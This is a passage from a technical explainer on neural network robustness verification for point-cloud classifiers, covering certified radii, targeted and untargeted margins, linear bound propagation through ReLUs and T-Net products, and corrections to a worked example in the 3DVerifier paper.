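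Ten steps are too few to halve such a bracket to a useful width, since getting below 0.00001 would take 37. A ten-step search has to grow ε more gradually, for example by doubling it until a test fails. Mu and colleagues do not describe their upward step, but the choice affects precision. With doubling from 0.05, five tests would bracket a radius of 0.554 between 0.4 and 0.8, and the other five would narrow this to a width of 0.0125. The first test would bracket a radius below 0.05, leaving nine to narrow the width to about 0.0001. In both cases the search reports the lower end of the bracket, so it can understate the radius but not overstate it.

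### Attack distances from Carlini–Wagner and PGD

Mu and colleagues use two attacks for comparison, and both approach ε_min from above. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the shift plus a penalty, which is positive as long as the original class is ahead and zero once another class has overtaken it. A larger weight on the penalty makes the label more likely to change but allows a larger shift, so CW tries several weights and keeps the smallest shift that succeeded. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches inside a ball of fixed size, so it has to be repeated with smaller balls to find a small shift.

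Neither PGD nor CW is guaranteed to find the smallest shift. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* gives an example in which PGD misses the worst case. For a five-layer PointNet with max pooling and 64 points, Mu and colleagues report an average certified l∞ radius of 0.0137, and average attack distances of 0.0222 for PGD and 0.0342 for CW. In the nine-layer version, the certified average was only 0.0051, and CW found smaller shifts than PGD, averaging 0.0201 against 0.0277. If the attacks succeeded on every cloud, the average ε_min is at most about 1.6 times the certified average in the first network and four times in the second. Using the smaller of the two attack distances for each cloud could narrow these ranges.

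A failed attack provides no upper bound, and an average over the successful attacks describes only the clouds that were easier to attack. PGD succeeded on fewer than 10% of the clouds for the networks with T-Nets, so Mu and colleagues left it out and compared their radii with CW alone.

The inequality ε_cert ≤ ε_min ≤ ε_att can also be used to check published tables. For any set of clouds, the smallest certified radius cannot exceed the smallest attack distance, because the cloud with the smallest attack distance has a certified radius no larger than that distance. For a five-layer PointNet with T-Nets, average pooling and 64 points, Mu and colleagues report a smallest l∞ radius of 0.021 and a smallest CW distance of 0.01. Rounding can't explain the difference, so either the figures come from different clouds or use different measures of the shift, or at least one is wrong. If the clouds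 and the measure are the same and the attack figure is right, the verifier has certified a radius within which the label changes.

### PCV: a verifier that works by attacking

The "point cloud-based network verifier" (PCV) verifies robustness by generating adversarial inputs, according to its abstract, so its results are not proofs. It moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the network's error, adds random noise scaled by the same ε, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. It then measures how many of the altered clouds the network still classifies correctly.

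Sarker and colleagues applied this to a PointNet trained on ten ModelNet classes, with 908 clouds for validation. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than without an attack. At 0.20 it was 43.1%, and somewhere between 0.25 and 0.30 it fell to the level of random guessing. They call the ε at which accuracy drops below 50% the tipping point.

If the network classifies the original cloud correctly and the altered one incorrectly, the altered cloud is a counterexample, and the actual size of the shift is an upper bound on ε_min for that object. This size can be larger than the nominal ε because of the added noise, and clipping can move points much farther if the original coordinates lie outside the range from 0 to 1. PCV establishes almost nothing about the clouds that the network still classified correctly, because it uses only one step in one direction, and a repeated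 attack such as PGD might well have succeeded. The tipping point therefore describes how the classifier's average accuracy declines under one particular attack, and is not a certified radius for any object.

Sarker and colleagues also describe a layer-by-layer calculation of the network's possible outputs. This would provide a proof if the result were guaranteed to include every possible output, but the algorithms in their paper contain only the attack.

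### A radius for each object or a share at one ε

There are two common ways to summarise the proofs for a set of test clouds. Mu and colleagues search for a certified radius for each cloud and report the average. Lorenz and colleagues fix a limit, such as ε = 0.01, and count how many clouds they can certify at that limit. Certified accuracy is this count divided by the total number of test clouds, including those the network misclassifies. Dividing by only the correctly classified clouds gives a different, usually higher figure.

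The average certified radius and the share of objects certified at a given ε can rank classifiers in opposite ways. Suppose one classifier has a certified radius of 0.009 for every object, and another has 0.002 for half of them and 0.012 for the other half. The first has the higher average, 0.009 against 0.007. But at ε = 0.01, none of its objects are certified, compared with 50% for the second. At ε = 0.005, the first has the higher share, 100% against 50%.

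An average radius doesn't show how much the radius varies between clouds. For a nine-layer PointNet with T-Nets, max pooling and 512 points, Mu and colleagues report an average l∞ radius of 0.109, but the smallest is 0.0003. The average also excludes misclassified clouds. Of the two max-pooling networks compared above, the five-layer one has the larger average radius but lower accuracy, at 73.55% compared with 81.22% for the nine-layer one.

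Certified accuracy accounts for wrong labels and is useful in practice if ε matches the shifts one expects. But it treats a radius just under ε the same as no radius, and a radius just over ε the same as one ten times larger. A result at ε = 0.01 therefore does not show what would happen at ε = 0.02.

A full list of radii avoids most of these problems, since anyone can count how many exceed a chosen ε. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* argues for reporting the whole distribution for this reason. However, finding the radii takes more computing time. One step of 3DVerifier's search took about 60 seconds for a nine-layer PointNet with 512 points, max pooling and no T-Nets. If that is the time for one cloud, ten steps for each of 100 clouds would take nearly 17 hours, while testing each cloud once at a fixed ε would take less than two hours.

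## Ruling out every wrong class or one chosen class

A certified radius also depends on which wrong classes the proof rules out. For a cloud classified as "chair", a proof may rule out every other class or only one, such as "table". Ruling out only "table" usually gives a larger radius, because the proof doesn't have to cover the 38 other wrong classes in ModelNet40. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different average radii for the same network and the same clouds.

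### Both goals in terms of the margin

In symbols, with y_c(P) and y_t(P) for the scores of the original class c and another class t on a cloud P, the margin is

m_t(P) = y_c(P) − y_t(P)

The network has targeted robustness against t at ε if

min { m_t(P) : P in S(ε) } > 0

It has untargeted robustness at ε if this holds for every class t other than c. A tie counts as a failure, as in the definition of ε_min.

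Each wrong class has its own smallest harmful shift. Let ε_min(t) be the smallest ε at which S(ε) contains a cloud where t has caught up with c. Then

ε_min = min { ε_min(t) : t ≠ c }

To see why, we can group the failing clouds by the class whose score matches or exceeds that of c. Every failing cloud belongs to at least one group and may belong to several. The nearest failing cloud overall is therefore the nearest in each of its groups, and no other group can contain a nearer one.

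By the same rule, if a verifier has found a certified radius against each wrong class, the smallest of these is a certified untargeted radius. Within it, all the margins are provably positive, so no wrong class can overtake c. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, define the untargeted radius of their verifier CROWN this way. So does *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which introduced CROWN's predecessor, Fast-Lin.

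The minimum has to include every wrong class. With 40 classes, proofs for 38 of the 39 wrong classes don't give an untargeted certificate, because the remaining class may be the one that overtakes c first. An attack has to succeed with only one wrong class.

### The nearest class need not be the runner-up

The toy classifier has three wrong classes. If each point may move by up to ε, the margins and distances are as follows.

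| Wrong class | Score on the original cloud | Smallest margin within ε | ε at which it can tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 0.25 − 0.5ε | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 − 2ε | 0.4 |

The untargeted value is 0.25, set by class C. Class B is the runner-up on the original cloud, but it is the hardest of the three to bring level with A. The scores of A and B both rise and fall with g₁, so lowering A's score also lowers B's, and the margin between them shrinks by only 0.5 per unit of ε. The margin between A and C starts out twice as large but shrinks four times as fast, because the attacker can lower A's score with one point and raise C's with the other.

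The order of the classes by distance also depends on the ball. Under the whole-cloud l₂ limit, the distances are 0.5 for B, 0.354 for C and 0.566 for D, so B is now closer than D. Under the whole-cloud l₁ limit, B and C are equally close at 0.5, and D is at 0.8. The attacker needs to move only one point to reach B but both points to reach C or D efficiently, and a shared limit counts both movements, which increases the distances to C and D.

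How far points must move before the label changes to a given class generally depends on both the size of that class's margin and how quickly a shift can reduce it. A class with a small margin on the original cloud is a likely candidate for the closest one, but a verifier that checks only the runner-up has not proved untargeted robustness, because the margin of another class may shrink faster.

### Thirty-nine margins, most of the work shared

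Checking 39 margins takes less than 39 times as long as checking one, because the checks share some of the computation. Before a verifier like CROWN can bound any margin, it needs a lower and an upper limit for the input of every ReLU. Those limits depend on the cloud, ε and the network's weights, but not on the wrong class t, so the verifier can compute them once and use them for every wrong class.

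The final step, using these limits to bound the margins, takes comparatively little computation. For a network with m layers of n neurons each and n outputs, Zhang and colleagues give about m·n³ operations for the last pass through the network and about m²·n³ in total. The total is larger because each earlier layer needs a similar pass to obtain its own limits. A ModelNet40 classifier has only 39 margins to bound, far fewer than the ReLU inputs in PointNet's shared layers.

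This saving applies only to margins tested at the same ε. Separate binary searches for each class would soon reach different values of ε, and each new value needs new limits. A single search avoids this by testing all margins together and passing an ε only if all are positive. It finds the untargeted radius but not the radius for each class.

The search can also drop classes it has already ruled out. At ε = 0.375 in the toy classifier, the smallest margins are 0.0625 for B, −0.25 for C and 0.05 for D. The test fails because of C, so the search moves to smaller values of ε. It has already ruled out B and D up to 0.375, so only C needs further tests.

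### Overtaking the original class or becoming the prediction

"The attack on class D succeeded" can mean that D scored higher than the original class, or that the network labelled the cloud D. The second condition is stricter because D must outscore every other class.

Let ε_win(t) be the smallest ε at which t can have the highest score of all classes, with ties again counting in t's favour. Any cloud where t has the highest score is also a cloud where t has caught up with c, so

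ε_win(t) ≥ ε_min(t)

In the toy classifier with ε = 0.4, the points can move to 0.6 and −0.9, where A and D both score 0.6 but C scores 0.9, so the label is C. D always scores exactly 0.3 less than C, so it never becomes the prediction however far the points move. This makes ε_win(D), and therefore the gap, infinite. B and C have no gap. C becomes the prediction just beyond ε = 0.25, and B just beyond ε = 0.5 if p₂ moves up at the same time to keep C's score low.

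Although the two distances can differ for a single class, their minimum over all the wrong classes is the same:

min { ε_win(t) : t ≠ c } = min { ε_min(t) : t ≠ c } = ε_min

To prove this, take any cloud on which some wrong class t scores at least as high as c, and let t* be the highest-scoring wrong class on that cloud. Then t* scores at least as high as t, and hence at least as high as c, so no class scores higher than t*. The cloud therefore also fails under the definition that requires a wrong class to have the highest score. Conversely, a wrong class with the highest score must score at least as high as c. Both definitions give the same set of failing clouds, and so the same nearest one.

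The choice of meaning therefore doesn't affect an untargeted proof. This is also why Alexandr and colleagues could leave the check for a third class out of their equations.

For a targeted proof, it matters which classes are compared with the target. Mu and colleagues require the original class to keep a higher score than the target class t. This is enough to show that the label cannot become t, but it can be more than necessary. A verifier that compares only A with D can certify only up to ε = 0.4. One that also compares C with D would find that C leads by a margin of 0.3 at every ε, which proves that D can never be the label.

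The same trick could work on a real network whenever a single third class outscores t throughout the ball. If different classes outscore t in different parts of the ball, the verifier has to divide the ball and check each part separately, or bound the maximum of several scores.

### Bounding the margin or bounding each score

As the earlier example with "chair" and "table" showed, a verifier that bounds each score separately can fail to prove a label safe. The toy classifier shows how much of the radius this can cost. A can fall to 1 − ε, and B can rise to 0.75 + 0.5ε. The lowest A stays above the highest B only while

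1 − ε > 0.75 + 0.5ε

which means ε below 1/6. Bounding the difference A − B directly gives 0.5, three times as much. A is lowest when p₁ moves down, but B is highest when p₁ moves up, so no single cloud has both.

Against C and D, the separate scores certify the same distance as the direct margin under the per-point limit. This is because A reaches its minimum when p₁ moves down and C reaches its maximum when p₂ moves down, and the attacker can do both at once. The whole-cloud l₂ limit forces the attacker to divide the movement between the points, so the separate scores certify only 0.25 against C, compared with 0.354 for the direct margin.

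Separate scores can even make the wrong class look easiest to reach. Under the per-point limit, the certified radii are 1/6 against B, 0.25 against C and 0.4 against D. The untargeted radius falls from 0.25 to 1/6, and B appears easiest to reach, although its score is the last that can reach A's as the limit grows.

The remedy is simple in an ordinary network. The output layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the same features z, plus a constant:

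y_c = W_c·z + b_c
y_t = W_t·z + b_t

The margin is therefore a weighted sum too:

y_c − y_t = (W_c − W_t)·z + (b_c − b_t)

The verifier can replace the output layer with this expression and bound the margin as if it were a single score. Where classes c and t put similar weights on a feature, the weights largely cancel before the verifier computes any bounds. Zhang and colleagues mention this substitution as an improvement on their basic formula, which subtracts separate bounds, and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* describes the same step. Bounding the scores separately would save little time, since it requires bounds on 40 scores instead of 39 margins.

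Mu and colleagues define their goal through the margin, but their worked example bounds the two class scores separately and then subtracts. The inputs are 1 and 0, and each can shift by up to 1. The example gives a lowest score of −1 for the original class and a highest score of 2.5 for the other class, so the smallest difference is −3.5 and the test fails. The −1 seems to be a mistake, because the stated lower bound on that score is minus the first input, which can reach 2. The lowest score should therefore be −2 and the smallest difference −4.5. The test result is right either way, because shifting the inputs to 0 and 1 gives the original class a score of 0 and the other class a score of 1.

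The example does not show how their program works on real networks. Both worst cases occur at the same inputs, 2 and 1, so combining the two linear bounds before minimising would also give −4.5.

### Runner-up, random and least likely targets

Researchers who report targeted radii have to choose a target for each test object. The instructions for a CROWN program, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, list the usual options: the least likely class (the one with the lowest score on the original input), the runner-up or a random class. The user can also ask for the untargeted radius.

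In the toy classifier, these options give quite different numbers:

| Target | Class | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | B | 0.5 |
| Least likely | D | 0.4 |
| Random | B, C or D | 0.383 on average |
| Untargeted | C | 0.25 |

In a real network, the runner-up class probably gives a smaller radius than the least likely class, because its margin starts out smaller. This is only a tendency, since the toy classifier reverses the order. The exact radius for any target class is always at least as large as the exact untargeted radius.

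The Fast-Lin paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, and the CROWN paper both report averages over 100 test images with random targets. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, the Fast-Lin paper gives an average certified l∞ radius of 0.0309. The average minimum was 0.0777 with an exact solver, and the average distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.0806. All three figures describe the distance to one random class, so the average untargeted ε_min is at most 0.0777 and probably smaller.

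The difference between the average distance for a random target class and the untargeted distance can grow with the number of classes. Suppose the points of a chair cloud must move at least 0.01 before the classifier labels it "stool", and at least 0.05 for each of the other 38 wrong classes. A random target gives 0.049 on average, almost five times the untargeted value of 0.01. If every test object had distances like these, an exact verifier at ε = 0.02 would certify about 97% of them against random targets and none against all classes.

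Random targets are reasonable for comparing two verifiers on the same network if both use the same targets. Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on the images and random targets from the Fast-Lin experiments. On two large networks, CROWN's average radii were between 19% and 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. Different targets could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Random targets are less suitable for measuring how safe a network is, because an attacker who only wants a wrong label will aim for the easiest class.

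### Which goal the 3DVerifier tables report

Mu and colleagues define both goals. They equate the minimum adversarial perturbation with untargeted robustness, but the optimisation problem that follows contains a single target class t, and a positive result shows only that the label can't become t. They don't state in the tables or appendices of the 2022 version whether the radii are targeted or untargeted, or how they chose any target. Their worked example has only two classes, so the two goals are the same there.

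Some indirect evidence suggests that Mu and colleagues used random targets to test 3DVerifier. 3DVerifier adapts the CNN-Cert framework, and the sample results that Boopathy and colleagues published with the CNN-Cert code list the setting "targettype = random". If Mu and colleagues kept that setting, their tables contain targeted radii. But this evidence is weak, because they may well have changed the setting and the sample results come from another program.

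If the radii in the tables are untargeted, they are lower bounds on ε_min, and one can compare them with any attack. If they are targeted, they are lower bounds only on the distance to one class, and ε_min may be smaller. The upper limits on the average ε_min would still hold, because they come from the attacks.

A mismatch of goals could also explain the table entry where the smallest certified radius, 0.021, exceeds the smallest attack distance, 0.01. An attack that reaches one class at 0.01 does not contradict a proof that a different class scores below the original label up to 0.021. For the same reason, targeted radii would weaken the argument that compares the l₂ results with the PGD attack to decide which ball 3DVerifier certifies. The argument from the ratio between the l₂ and l∞ radii would remain valid, because the inequality it uses holds for each target class separately.

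### Targeted attacks on point clouds

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the network assigns that label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success. The Carlini–Wagner attack can do either with a small change to its penalty. In the targeted version, the penalty is zero only when the chosen class has the highest score.

In an early study of attacks on point clouds, *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) report success rates above 99% for all their targeted attacks on ModelNet40. Some attacks added points, either individually or in one to three clusters with recognisable shapes, such as balls and small airplanes.

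Such a success rate shows that an attacker can usually steer the network to a label of their choice, but it doesn't show how far the points had to move. To compare an attack with a proof, one needs the size of the shift for the same object and the same target:

ε_cert(t) ≤ ε_min(t) ≤ ε_win(t) ≤ attack distance for t

Loose bounds and a weak attack can still cause a gap between the two ends, but now part of the gap may also arise because t overtakes c well before it can beat the remaining classes. A better verifier of the margin or a better attack can't remove that part.

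A targeted attack can miss its target and still succeed as an untargeted attack. In the toy classifier, an attack aimed at D fails at every ε, but it may move the points to 0.6 and −0.9, where the label is already C. Estimates of ε_min based on targeted attacks should therefore count every change of label, not only changes to the target class. Attacking all 39 wrong classes in turn and keeping the smallest successful shift gives a more thorough untargeted attack, but takes up to 39 times as much computation.

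### When each goal is appropriate

Untargeted robustness is the natural goal when any wrong label is a problem, or when nobody knows which mistake an attacker would want. Unlike targeted robustness, it guarantees that the label stays the same. If a proof only rules out the label "table" for a chair, the classifier could still label the chair a stool or a bench.

Untargeted robustness counts all mistakes equally. ModelNet40 has separate classes for desks and tables, and for flower pots, plants and vases. The untargeted radius of a desk may be tiny only because some desks look like tables, and for many purposes that confusion is harmless. A vehicle will probably still brake if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, but it may not if it mistakes the pedestrian for a drifting plastic bag. In such cases a targeted proof against the dangerous class is more useful, and it may succeed at shifts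 where an untargeted proof is impossible.

If several mistakes are dangerous, the verifier can take the minimum radius over just those classes. Someone has to choose these classes before looking at the results, since a list drawn up afterwards could leave out the ones with small radii.

Reporting a radius for every wrong class avoids having to choose. For the toy classifier, the three radii show that the label stays A below ε = 0.25 and that C is the only possible wrong label between 0.25 and 0.4. From 0.4 the margin proofs no longer exclude D, and from 0.5 they no longer exclude B. A user who can tolerate C but not B or D could therefore accept shifts below 0.4, whereas with the untargeted radius alone the limit would be 0.25.

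## How a verifier bounds the margin

To certify a cloud at a given ε, a verifier needs a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. 3DVerifier and 3DCertify both find one by linear bound propagation. They enclose each nonlinear step of the network between two linear functions, combine these into one linear function of the points that never exceeds the margin, and compute its minimum over the ball. If the minimum is positive, the cloud is certified.

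Mu and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network with two inputs, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, each of which can shift by up to ε:

p₃ = p₁ + p₂, p₄ = p₂ − p₁
p₅ = ReLU(p₃), p₆ = ReLU(p₄)
p₇ = p₅ + p₆, p₈ = p₆
p₉ = p₇·p₁, p₁₀ = p₈·p₂
p₁₁ = p₉, p₁₂ = p₁₀ − p₉

The last two numbers are the scores of two classes. On the original input they are 1 and −1, so the first class leads by 2. The fourth line imitates the T-Net by multiplying the inputs by p₇ and p₈, which the network computes from both inputs.

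### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose the verifier has already bounded the input z of a ReLU between l and u. If l is at least zero, the output is z, and if u is at most zero, the output is zero. Both cases are linear, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate the ReLU.

If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU can switch, and the verifier needs two lines:

upper line: u·(z − l)/(u − l)
lower line: α·z, with α between 0 and 1

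The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it stays below this line. The lower line passes through the origin and is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Mu and colleagues set α to 1 if u is larger than |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimises the area between the ReLU and the lower line, which is

α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2

The expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one of the two ends of α's range. (One formula in their appendix wrongly gives the lower line as z in both cases, but the coefficients listed next to it are correct.) *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another common choice, a lower line with the same slope as the upper one.

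In the example with ε = 1, p₃ lies between −1 and 3, and p₄ between −3 and 1. Both ReLUs can switch, and the rule gives

p₃ ≤ p₅ ≤ 0.75·p₃ + 0.75
0 ≤ p₆ ≤ 0.25·p₄ + 0.75

The bound becomes loose at this step because the lines allow outputs that the ReLU cannot produce from the same input. When p₃ is 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. When p₃ is −1, the lower line allows −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

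For ε below 0.5, p₃ stays positive and p₄ stays negative, so neither ReLU can switch and both bounds are exact. In large networks too, the bounds get looser as ε grows and more ReLUs can switch.

### Substituting backwards to the points

The verifier starts at the output, where the margin is a known weighted sum of the last layer's features. It then works backwards and keeps a statement of the form

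margin ≥ A·z + c

where z holds the outputs of the current layer, A their coefficients and c a constant. To move back through a linear layer, z = W·v + b, it inserts the formula for z:

A·z + c = (A·W)·v + (A·b + c)

This step loses no precision. According to Mu and colleagues, it covers convolutions, batch normalisation (a rescaling of features) and average pooling. PointNet's shared layers are also linear apart from their ReLUs, and the verifier treats them as convolutions applied to one point at a time.

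When the verifier moves back through a ReLU, it replaces the neuron's output with the lower line if the output's coefficient is positive, because a small output then reduces the margin. If the coefficient is negative, a large output reduces the margin, so the verifier uses the upper line. When it reaches the points, it has a linear expression in their coordinates, and the dual norm gives the lowest value of that expression in the ball.

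To find l and u for a ReLU, the verifier treats the ReLU's input as the output of a smaller network and runs the same backward procedure from there. It does this layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the points.

It might seem simpler to keep only a lowest and a highest value for every neuron and pass these forward, a method known as interval bound propagation. For p₇ = p₅ + p₆ at ε = 1, this gives a highest value of 3 + 1 = 4. Backward substitution gives

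p₇ ≤ 0.75·(p₁ + p₂) + 0.75 + 0.25·(p₂ − p₁) + 0.75 = 0.5·p₁ + p₂ + 1.5

which is at most 3.5. The improvement comes from p₁, which raises one term and lowers the other, so part of its effect cancels. Intervals discard the information that both terms depend on the same input. The true maximum is 3.

Intervals give a tighter lower bound than backward substitution. Backward substitution gives p₇ ≥ p₁ + p₂, which can be as low as −1, while intervals give the correct minimum of 0, since p₇ is a sum of two ReLU outputs. The looser lower bound matters a great deal later in the example.

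In deeper networks, intervals usually certify a much smaller radius than linear bounds. Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on transformers that process sentences, in which each word's vector influences the others. They let the vector of one word in a Yelp review change, and measured the change in the l₂ norm. With one layer, the average certified radius was 0.483 with linear bounds and 0.00031 with intervals. With three layers, it was 0.072 with linear bounds, about a hundred million times the radius from intervals.

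The linear bounds also became looser as networks got deeper. Shi and colleagues found an upper bound on the radius by searching the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. The average certified radius was 48% of the distance to that word with one layer but 7% with three. Each layer's loose bounds widen the intervals used to construct the next layer's linear bounds, so the errors accumulate.

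### CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN and DeepPoly are the two best-known versions of linear bound propagation. 3DVerifier resembles CROWN, while Lorenz and colleagues built 3DCertify to work with existing verifiers such as DeepPoly. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* that researchers generally consider CROWN and DeepPoly equivalent on ReLU networks.

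A PointNet with average pooling and no T-Nets contains only linear layers and ReLUs, so 3DVerifier and 3DCertify should certify about the same l∞ radius for it. But for a five-layer network of this kind with 64 points, Mu and colleagues report average radii of 0.0122 for 3DVerifier and 0.0080 for 3DCertify. The relaxations don't explain this gap, but different target classes, search settings or implementation details might.

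The same propagation can start from something other than a ball. To certify rotations, Lorenz and colleagues first bound each point's new coordinates by linear functions of the angle. If a point (x, y, z) turns about the z axis by an angle θ, its new first coordinate is x·cos θ − y·sin θ. For angles centred on zero, they replace this by

x − y·θ + R

and use interval arithmetic to find two constants that enclose the error R. The rest of the calculation goes through the network as before, except that the verifier minimises the final expression over the range of angles instead of over a ball.

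The error R shrinks with the square of the angle. For the point (1, 1, 1) and rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, R can lie between about −2.47 and 1.23, a range too wide to be much use. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, R is at most about 0.004 in size.

### The product in the T-Net

Shifting the points changes both their coordinates and the matrix that the T-Net outputs. Each coordinate of a transformed point is therefore a sum of three products in which both factors vary.

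Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Plotted above this rectangle, the product x·y forms a saddle. 3DVerifier encloses it between two planes, which Mu and colleagues took from the transformer verifier of Shi and colleagues:

x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
x·y ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

The product minus the lower plane is (x − l_x)·(y − l_y), and the upper plane minus the product is (x − l_x)·(u_y − y). Neither difference can be negative inside the rectangle, so both planes are valid bounds.

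In the example at ε = 1, the first product is p₉ = p₇·p₁. The verifier's limits are −1 to 3.5 for p₇ and 0 to 2 for p₁, so the planes are −p₁ and 2·p₇ − p₁ + 2. At the four corners they take these values:

| p₇ | p₁ | Lower plane | Product | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 2 | −2 | 7 | 7 |

Each plane equals the product at three corners of the rectangle and is off by 9 at the fourth. In general, the largest error is the rectangle's area, (u_x − l_x)·(u_y − l_y), which here is 4.5 × 2 = 9.

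When both ranges are narrow, the error is small. If a coordinate lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and a matrix entry between 0.9 and 1.1, a plane is off by at most 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. But a transformed coordinate is the sum of three such products, so its error can reach 0.012, slightly more than the 0.01 the point was allowed to move. In the second T-Net of the original PointNet, each output is a sum of 64 products.

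Mu and colleagues may not have had to handle that second T-Net, because the layer list for their 13-layer "full PointNet" contains only one, placed before the shared layers.

The two planes are the best possible in one sense. Following Shi and colleagues, Mu and colleagues derive them by minimising the volume between plane and saddle. The derivation also yields a second pair with exactly the same volume. For the lower bound, the alternative is

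x·y ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

which is exact at the corner where the first plane is worst. 3DVerifier always uses the first pair, although the second may give a better bound on the margin for a particular cloud.

### Forward through the product, backward elsewhere

Backward substitution takes a lot of computation once it reaches the T-Net's product, in which one factor belongs to a single point and the other depends on the whole cloud. To continue, the verifier would have to propagate coefficients that link each point to every other point back through every layer of the T-Net.

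Shi and colleagues had met the same problem in transformers, where each word's vector depends on all the other words. 3DVerifier adapts their solution:

1. For each factor of the product, find lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the input points, using backward substitution.
2. Insert these bounds into the two planes. The result is a pair of linear functions of the input points that encloses the product, and the verifier stores it.
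3. For any later neuron, substitute backwards as usual until the product layer, then use the stored functions to jump straight to the input.

The second step is the forward part, because it builds each layer's bounds from those of earlier layers. In the example, the upper plane for p₉ is 2·p₇ − p₁ + 2, and the upper bound on p₇ is 0.5·p₁ + p₂ + 1.5. Substituting this bound for p₇ gives p₉ ≤ 2·p₂ + 5. When the verifier later bounds the scores, it can use this formula without going back through the ReLUs.

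For a transformer with m layers and n words, Shi and colleagues estimate that the mixture reduces the number of coefficient matrices from the order of m²·n² to m²·n. They also tested it on small transformers, again with one changed word in a Yelp review and the l₂ norm:

| Method | Average certified radius | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 |
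| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 |

The mixed method was more than five times as fast as the backward one and gave up almost none of the radius.

This result may not fully apply to point clouds. The estimate assumes that only a few words change, which keeps the stored functions short. In a point cloud, every point can move, so each stored function may need three coefficients per point, or 3,072 for a cloud of 1,024 points. In the 2022 version of their paper, Mu and colleagues report that verification takes about as long with T-Nets as without, but they don't compare the mixed method with a purely backward one.

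### The example at ε = 1

The second product, p₁₀ = p₈·p₂, works in the same way. The limits are 0 to 1 for p₈ and −1 to 1 for p₂, and the planes give −p₈ ≤ p₁₀ ≤ p₈. After substituting back to the inputs, the verifier has these bounds on the two scores:

−p₁ ≤ p₁₁ ≤ 2·p₂ + 5
0.25·p₁ − 2.25·p₂ − 5.75 ≤ p₁₂ ≤ 0.75·p₁ + 0.25·p₂ + 0.75

With p₁ between 0 and 2 and p₂ between −1 and 1, the first score lies between −2 and 7, and the second between −8 and 2.5. The margin therefore lies between −2 − 2.5 = −4.5 and 7 − (−8) = 15.

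Mu and colleagues print the interval as −3.5 to 3, but the true range is −1 to 12. Their lower end reflects the mistaken score of −1 noted earlier. Their upper end is too low, since the inputs 2 and 1 give scores of 6 and −6, a margin of 12. These errors are in the illustration and don't affect the method.

### Carrying the search to its end

Mu and colleagues then explain that binary search would reduce ε and repeat the calculation, but they don't give the result. The search would end at 0.5:

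| ε | Verifier's lower bound on the margin | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −1 |

Below 0.5, neither ReLU can switch, so p₇ is p₁ + p₂ and p₈ is zero. The margin is then 2·p₁·(p₁ + p₂). Both factors are smallest when both inputs move down by the full ε, so the smallest margin is

2·(1 − ε)·(1 − 2ε)

The verifier finds exactly this value, because the lower plane touches the product at that corner. The bound is positive for every ε below 0.5 and zero at 0.5.

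The answer of 0.5 is the best possible if a tie counts as a failure. Both scores are zero at p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = −0.5, so ε_min is then 0.5, and the verifier certifies every smaller ε.

The paper's example accepts ties, which makes the true limit 5/6, or about 0.833. Between 0.5 and 5/6, the shifts can produce ties but can't put the second class ahead. For instance, when p₁ is positive and p₁ + p₂ is zero or less, both ReLUs output zero, so both scores are zero. The second class can overtake the first only when p₂ is more than five times p₁. Since p₁ can fall to 1 − ε and p₂ can rise to ε, this is possible only when ε exceeds 5/6. The verifier still stops at 0.5, which is 60% of the true limit.

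Half of this gap comes from the lower bound on p₇. Above ε = 0.5, the verifier allows p₇ to be negative, because the lower line for p₅ has slope 1. If we choose slope 0 for that line, the lower bound on p₇ becomes 0. The planes then give

margin = 2·p₉ − p₁₀ ≥ 2·(1 − ε)·p₇ − ε·p₈ = 2·(1 − ε)·p₅ + (2 − 3ε)·p₆

Since p₅ and p₆ are never negative, the margin can't be negative as long as ε is at most 2/3. Changing one slope extends the certified limit from 0.5 to 2/3, if ties are acceptable. At ε = 1, the same change raises the lower bound on the margin from −4.5 to −1, the true minimum.

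Minimising the area had given slope 1, because p₃ can be much further above zero than below it. The area measures how well a line fits one ReLU, but the verifier's purpose is to bound the margin, and the line with the smallest area may not give the tightest bound.

### Tuning the slopes and splitting the problem

Later verifiers therefore search for good slopes instead of following a fixed rule. As *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) explains, α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can stop at any time and still have a sound bound. But even the best slopes leave a gap, so α-CROWN may fail to prove a true statement.

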